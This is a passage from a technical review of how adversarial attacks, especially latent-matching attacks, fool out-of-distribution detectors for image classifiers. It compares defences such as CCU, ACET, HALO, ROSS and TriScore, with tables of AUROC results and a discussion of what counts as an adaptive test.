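This is a weighted average of the classifier's probability and 1/M, the value for a pure guess. The formula assumes in advance that ID and OOD inputs are equally likely, as the experiments do.

Each density is a mixture of 100 Gaussians fitted to the pixels. Every OOD Gaussian must be at least twice as wide as the widest ID Gaussian, so the ID density falls faster with distance. In an example with ten classes and a single pixel value x, both densities are centred at zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for ID and 2 for OOD. If the classifier is always 100% confident, CCU's confidence falls from 70% at x = 0 to 38% at x = 2 and 10.4% at x = 4.

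A latent match copies the classifier's probabilities from the target sample but leaves both pixel densities unchanged. The example assumes the best case for the attacker, a fully confident classifier, and confidence still falls almost to 10%. The attacker can raise it only by moving the image to where the ID density is higher, and the budget limits how far it can move.

Meinke and Hein prove an upper limit on confidence for every image within distance R of a given image. They calculate the ID density as if the image had moved R straight towards every ID Gaussian, and the OOD density as if it had moved R straight away from every OOD Gaussian. No single move can do all of this, so the limit is conservative. With ten classes, confidence stays below 11% wherever the ID density is at most about 1/89 of the OOD density.

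The distance is a Mahalanobis distance on the pixels, in which a change in the direction where the data vary least can count up to 1,000 times as much as an equal change in the direction where they vary most. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar colours, and random noise breaks this pattern everywhere, so noise should be very far from photographs by this measure.

Meinke and Hein started from 200 images of uniform noise and found the largest ball around each one in which CCU guarantees a confidence below 1.1 times that of a pure guess. They then attacked ten methods inside those balls, using 500 steps and 50 restarts to maximise each method's confidence or ID score. The table gives AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the ID data.

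| Detector | Plain noise | Optimised noise |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.968 | 0.000 |
| ODIN | 0.988 | 0.000 |
| Mahalanobis, final features | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Deep Ensemble | 0.966 | 0.000 |
| Outlier Exposure | 0.988 | 0.000 |
| Confidence-calibrated classifier | 0.730 | 0.253 |
| ACET | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| CCU | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Most of these detectors recognise plain noise almost perfectly but fail completely once an attacker optimises it. The attack on CCU was adaptive because it targeted CCU's final confidence. It searched a ball around each noise image. The balls were large enough for some optimised images to end up far from the original noise, but none contained a training or test image. Even if every ball contained an image at CCU's 11% confidence limit, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 would be at least 0.947, because CCU gives only 5.3% of the real test images a confidence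 below 11%.

The protection costs little accuracy. CCU's error rate on CIFAR-10 was 5.8%, compared with 5.6% for the ordinary classifier.

The guarantee is much weaker for OOD images that resemble photographs. Where the ID and OOD densities are equal, the formula averages the classifier's output with a uniform prediction, so a latent match could raise confidence to 55% in a ten-class problem. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, CCU's AUROC was only 0.802 without an attack. An attacker could therefore start from an unrelated photograph or a smooth pattern instead of noise. Meinke and Hein did not run their worst-case attack from such images.

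### The objection about high dimensions

Liang and colleagues object that Gaussian mixtures have trouble converging on high-dimensional data such as medical images. CCU's experiments used images with at most 3,072 values, and a ResNet-18 input has about 49 times as many.

The theorem itself holds in any number of dimensions. Take one ID Gaussian with standard deviation σ and one OOD Gaussian with standard deviation 2σ, again with the same centre. In d dimensions, the ratio of the ID density to the OOD density at distance r from the centre is

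2^d · exp(−3r² / 8σ²)

The two densities are equal at r = 1.36σ√d, and a typical ID sample is at about σ√d. The boundary is therefore about 36% further out than a typical sample however large d is, but the change across it becomes sharper as d grows.

Fitting the model is harder because Meinke and Hein's distance requires a covariance matrix of the pixels. For a 224 by 224 colour image, this matrix has 22.7 billion entries and takes about 91 gigabytes at 32 bits per entry. Estimating the matrix also requires many images. Liang and colleagues trained their lung-scan classifier on 2,022 scans, which show variation in at most 2,021 directions. A greyscale scan of that size has 50,176 dimensions, so without more data the distance in most directions would depend on a minimum value the designer sets by hand.

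One way around this is to model density in a smaller learned space. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that densities from a latent-space diffusion model perform as well as leading detectors on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark. But such a density depends only on the encoder's latent vector, so an attacker who matches that vector also matches the density. This approach therefore lacks the property that protects CCU.

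### Reconstruction error

Liang and colleagues argue that their basic attack cannot fool a detector that uses an autoencoder's reconstruction error. If the optimised noise has exactly the same encoding as the target image, the decoder reconstructs the target instead of the noise. The error is then the distance between the noise and the target's reconstruction, which they say helps to identify the noise as OOD. They did not test this.

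The reconstruction error is large at the attack budgets used. Suppose the noise starts at an L2 distance of 148 from a photograph, the attack moves it by at most 20, and the autoencoder reconstructs the photograph with an error of 10. The optimised image is then at least 128 from the photograph. If the autoencoder gives both images the same reconstruction, the optimised image's reconstruction error is at least 118.

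An adaptive attacker would not copy the autoencoder's latent vector. Algorithm 1 accepts any differentiable score as f, so the attacker can match the target's reconstruction error instead, just as Liang and colleagues matched Glow's likelihood. If the system also uses a detector on a separate classifier, the attacker can minimise

‖f(x) − f(x_in)‖² + λ(‖x − D(E(x))‖ − ‖x_in − D(E(x_in))‖)²

where f is the classifier's encoder and λ sets the weight of the second condition.

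The budget should still prevent this when the attack starts from noise. The reconstruction error cannot be smaller than the distance from the image to the nearest one the decoder can produce, and the attack can reduce this distance by at most ε. A linear decoder with 512 inputs can produce only a 512-dimensional set of images. Uniform noise at 224 by 224 pixels is typically about 112 from such a set, so a budget of 20 leaves an error of at least 92, or 0.24 per colour value. A nonlinear decoder with 512 inputs can produce a curved set, but that set is also unlikely to come close to most noise images. For noise the size of CIFAR-10 images, with 128 decoder inputs and a budget of 10, the same calculation leaves an error of at least 5.7, or 0.10 per value, which is a narrower margin if the autoencoder is blurry.

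The attacker does better to start from an image that the autoencoder already rebuilds well, such as a smooth medical scan. Suppose the error on the scan is 0.05 per value, or 19.4 in total, and a matching attack adds a pattern that the autoencoder fails to rebuild at all. If the attack has a budget of 5, the value Liang and colleagues used for their X-ray, and the pattern is unrelated to the existing error, the total rises by only about 3%, to √(19.4² + 5²) = 20.0. The detector would then accept the attacked scan if it accepted the original.

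Requiring both a plausible latent vector and a small reconstruction error from the same autoencoder is a stronger test. An image that passes must resemble the picture decoded from its latent vector. If that vector matches a real photograph's, the image must resemble the photograph's reconstruction, so it may no longer be OOD.

### Training on attacked outliers

Another group of defences changes the classifier itself. Outlier Exposure trains a classifier to give uniform probabilities on a set of OOD images. ACET, one of the earliest robust versions, first attacks each of those images and then trains on the result. ATOM adds an extra class for OOD inputs and attacks some of the training outliers to bring them closer to the detector's boundary. ALOE also attacks the ID images. As Lyons Keenan and colleagues write it, ALOE minimises

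E_in[max_δ CE(f(x + δ), y)] + λ · E_out[max_δ CE(f(x′ + δ), U)]

where CE is the cross-entropy error, y is the correct label and U gives every class the same probability. Each maximum is over all changes δ within the budget, and PGD approximates it. ATD instead trains a separate network to distinguish ID from OOD features. The features come from a classifier that already resists adversarial examples, and a generator supplies additional outliers.

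This training can stop a matching attack by making a match impossible within the budget. Suppose a ten-class classifier gives nearly uniform probabilities to every image in the ball around the starting image, but gives the target 95% confidence in one class and spreads the rest evenly over the others. The target's top logit is then ln(0.95/0.0056) = 5.1 higher than its other logits, while each image in the ball has nearly equal logits. No image in the ball can have the target's logits, so none can have its latent vector. With CCU, an attacker can still match the latent vector but gains nothing from it.

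ACET's results support this reasoning. On CIFAR-10, Meinke and Hein found no optimised noise image with a confidence above the median for real images. The attack would have produced one if it had exactly matched the latent of any test image in the more confident half. On CIFAR-100, the attack produced images above the median from 3.5% of the starting points, and ACET's AUROC was 0.958. ACET offers no guarantee, so a better search might find more.

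The protection depends on which attacks the training includes. The ACET model in these experiments learned from attacked small photographs. Meinke and Hein also trained a version on attacked uniform noise, using an L∞ budget of 0.3. Despite this training on noise, its AUROC fell to 0.359 on CIFAR-10 and 0.054 on house numbers. They explain that the L∞ balls used in training overlap little with the large, differently shaped balls used in the test.

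HALO, from 2025, adapts a training method called TRADES. Instead of training only on attacked images, TRADES trains on the original image and adds a penalty when an attack changes the output:

CE(f(x), y) + β · max_δ KL(f(x), f(x + δ))

KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and β sets the weight of robustness relative to ordinary accuracy. Lyons Keenan and colleagues extend this to attacks on the detector that start from both ID and OOD images. They also use a second, ordinary classifier to place the boundaries more sensibly, because robust training tends to make the margin around them too wide.

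Averaged over the OpenOOD datasets, HALO's AUROC was 3.15 percentage points higher than the next best method's without an attack. The gain was 6.79 points when the attacker altered only OOD images, 8.99 when the attacker altered only ID images, and 5.44 when the attacker altered both. Of these attacks, only the one on OOD images alone resembles a matching attack, which leaves ID images unchanged. When the attacker altered only OOD images, with a budget of 8/255, HALO's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was about 0.80.

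AROS (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2025) generates artificial OOD feature vectors in unlikely parts of the feature space, so it does not need outlier images. It trains the network so that small disturbances to the features die out. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, its AUROC under attack was 0.801, compared with 0.378 for earlier methods.

HALO's budget of 8/255 allows a far smaller change than the matching attack's L2 budget of 10, so its result is weak evidence of resistance to that attack. Liang and colleagues see promise in energy-based models such as JEM if the amount of computation is acceptable, although JEM failed when their attack started from a spiral.

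### Certificates for a whole ball

A failed attack does not prove that no attack would succeed. Similarly, Liang and colleagues argue that the space of OOD images is too large for any test set to prove that a detector catches, say, 90% of them, and they ask whether an evaluation could avoid relying on OOD samples. A certificate partly meets this aim, because it covers every image in a ball, including any that a matching attack could produce there.

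Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein introduced such a certificate in 2020 with GOOD. They calculate, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values each unit could take for any image in the ball, then train the network to keep the resulting upper limit on confidence low for OOD images. Their later method, ProoD, leaves the main classifier alone and certifies a small additional network that distinguishes ID from OOD images. It combines the two with a weighted average like CCU's.

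For CIFAR-10, both methods use an L∞ radius of 0.01. This covers the changes with which Kaya and colleagues defeated ReAct, but it allows an L2 change of at most 0.55, about one-eighteenth of the matching attack's budget. CCU certifies much larger balls around noise because it computes its limit from simple pixel densities instead of tracking possible values through a deep network.

### Stability under random noise

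ROSS, a post-hoc detector that Stoica and colleagues proposed in 2026, makes 25 copies of the input, adds different Gaussian noise to each one and computes an existing score for all of them. It then takes the median score m and the median absolute deviation s, which measures how much the scores vary. The final score is

min(T, m) + max(0, m − T) · (1 + λ/s)

The threshold T is the 5th percentile of m on real validation images, and λ is 0.05. Suppose T = 0.6 and two images both have a median of 0.9. If s is 0.01 for one and 0.1 for the other, their final scores are 2.40 and 1.05. An image with a median of 0.5 has a final score of 0.5 however stable it is. The threshold is necessary because a network can give unfamiliar images scores that are low but very stable.

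The amount of noise determines how much ordinary performance ROSS loses in exchange for robustness. The table shows ROSS's AUROC on CIFAR-10 with GEN as the underlying score. The attacker raises the scores of OOD images.

| Noise standard deviation | No attack | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.557 | 0.189 |
| 0.05 | 0.896 | 0.793 | 0.667 | 0.439 |
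| 0.1 | 0.847 | 0.788 | 0.716 | 0.543 |
| 0.25 | 0.588 | 0.577 | 0.572 | 0.505 |

Stoica and colleagues chose 0.1. The best version of ROSS, which uses fDBD as the underlying score, had an AUROC of 0.588 at 8/255. PRO, an earlier method that searches for a small change that lowers the score, had only 0.196 with fDBD. This difference is the source of the reported gain of up to 40 points, but ROSS with fDBD still accepted 82% of the attacked images at the usual threshold. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 0.447.

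The attacks started from existing OOD datasets rather than random noise, so they do not show whether a matched noise image would look unstable. A rough estimate suggests that its stability depends on how far the attack had to move the image. Suppose the network is roughly linear nearby and only ten directions in the image affect the ten logits. Added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a typical length of 0.1 × √10 = 0.32 within those directions. It would disturb the logits about a third as much as the attack did if the attack needed a change of length 1 there, but only about 3% as much if it needed a change of length 10. A larger budget may therefore allow a match in a region where the network is less sensitive, which would be harder for ROSS to detect.

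Instability is not a reliable sign of OOD data. Using s alone and treating low variation as a sign of ID data, Stoica and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.705 on CIFAR-10, but 0.344 on CIFAR-100 and 0.384 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, OOD images usually had more stable scores than ID images. The full ROSS score had an AUROC of 0.842 on ImageNet, the same to three decimals as the median alone.

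An attacker could also match the target under noise by minimising the average of

‖f(x + η) − f(x_in + η)‖²

over many noise patterns η. If the average were zero, the noisy copies of both images would have the same scores, and ROSS could not tell them apart. This is a demanding condition. Matching 512 latent entries for 25 fixed noise patterns means matching 12,800 numbers with only 3,072 colour values. But ROSS reduces all the copies to a median and a spread, so an attacker who targets this detector needs to match only two numbers.

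Stoica and colleagues tried an attack on ROSS that averages gradients over five noisy copies, with a budget of 4/255. It was weaker than the plain attack on the underlying score, leaving AUROC about 3 points higher. They argue that averaging helps only when the noise is much stronger, because it makes the gradient less precise. That may explain the result, but a less precise gradient also means the search may have missed stronger attacks. Tramèr and colleagues had reduced detection to zero on another noise-based defence by averaging their matching loss over noisy copies.

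### Several signals at once

Gursoy and Mansard designed TriScore to make it harder for an attack to preserve every signal a detector uses. It combines three:

- the energy score, after subtracting the average logits of real images;
- the gap between the top logit and the next four, relative to how quickly that gap changes with the late features;
- the change in the predicted probabilities when the image is flipped or slightly cropped.

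TriScore gives more weight to whichever signal looks least like real data. Against ten attacks on the classifier alone, its average AUROC ranged from 0.621 to 0.720 across four ImageNet classifiers. It had the highest average of the 16 detectors on each classifier, though sometimes by less than a point.

Matching the latent vector of the original image would not necessarily defeat TriScore, because the latent vectors of the flipped and cropped versions could still differ. But an attacker could match all three views. On ResNet-50, the features that TriScore uses go through only an average and a linear layer, so the gradient of the gap depends only on which five classes have the largest logits. The three signals are then functions of the three views' logits. Matching all three latent vectors would mean matching 3 × 2,048 = 6,144 numbers, far fewer than the 150,528 colour values in the image.

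Instead of this attack, Gursoy and Mansard ran their own adaptive test, which altered real photographs with a budget of 4/255. A weight λ set how much evading TriScore counted relative to changing the predicted class. The table gives the share of images for which the alteration did both.

| Classifier | λ = 0 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 70.7% | 26.2% | 24.2% |
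| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 87.4% | 17.6% | 14.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 82.4% | 86.5% | 80.6% | 24.7% | 20.2% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 31.0% | 21.6% |

Gursoy and Mansard conclude that TriScore does not resist an attacker who knows about it, and they claim robustness only against attacks on the classifier. The table also shows that an evaluation using only λ = 4 could have suggested that TriScore resists such an attacker, because the attack succeeds 15% to 24% of the time at that weight, compared with 86% to 99% at a better one.

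### What counts as an adaptive test

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen published defences against adversarial examples, although the designers had tried to use adaptive attacks. In 2021, Bryniarski and colleagues introduced an attack for fooling a classifier and a detector with the same image. They found that adding the two losses often pushes the search too far towards one aim. Their method removes the part of each gradient that conflicts with the other, and it completely evaded four detectors.

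The attacks on newer OOD detectors vary widely in how well they meet this standard.

| Defence | Starting images | Budget | Attack on the complete detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCU, ACET | Uniform noise | Large balls that CCU certifies | Yes, 500 steps and 50 restarts |
| Reconstruction error, as Liang and colleagues discuss it | None | None | No |
| HALO | OOD images from standard datasets | 8/255 | Yes |
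| ROSS | OOD images from standard datasets | Up to 8/255 | Only at 4/255, with five noisy copies |
| TriScore | ImageNet photographs | 4/255 | Yes, 40 steps without restarts |

Only the tests of CCU and ACET combine noise, a large budget and full knowledge of the detector, and they maximise confidence instead of matching a target sample. This makes no difference for CCU inside the certified balls, where the limit on confidence holds for every image. For ACET, maximising confidence is a good test of whether the attacker can reach the latent vector of a photograph classified with high confidence, but it does not rule out a match to one classified with low confidence.

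An adaptive attack should also be at least as strong as a simpler one, because an attacker who knows how ROSS works can still use the plain attack on its underlying score. The lower of the two AUROC values is therefore the better estimate of ROSS's robustness. When the adaptive attack does worse, as it did here, researchers should check whether more noisy copies, more steps or another loss would improve it before crediting the defence.
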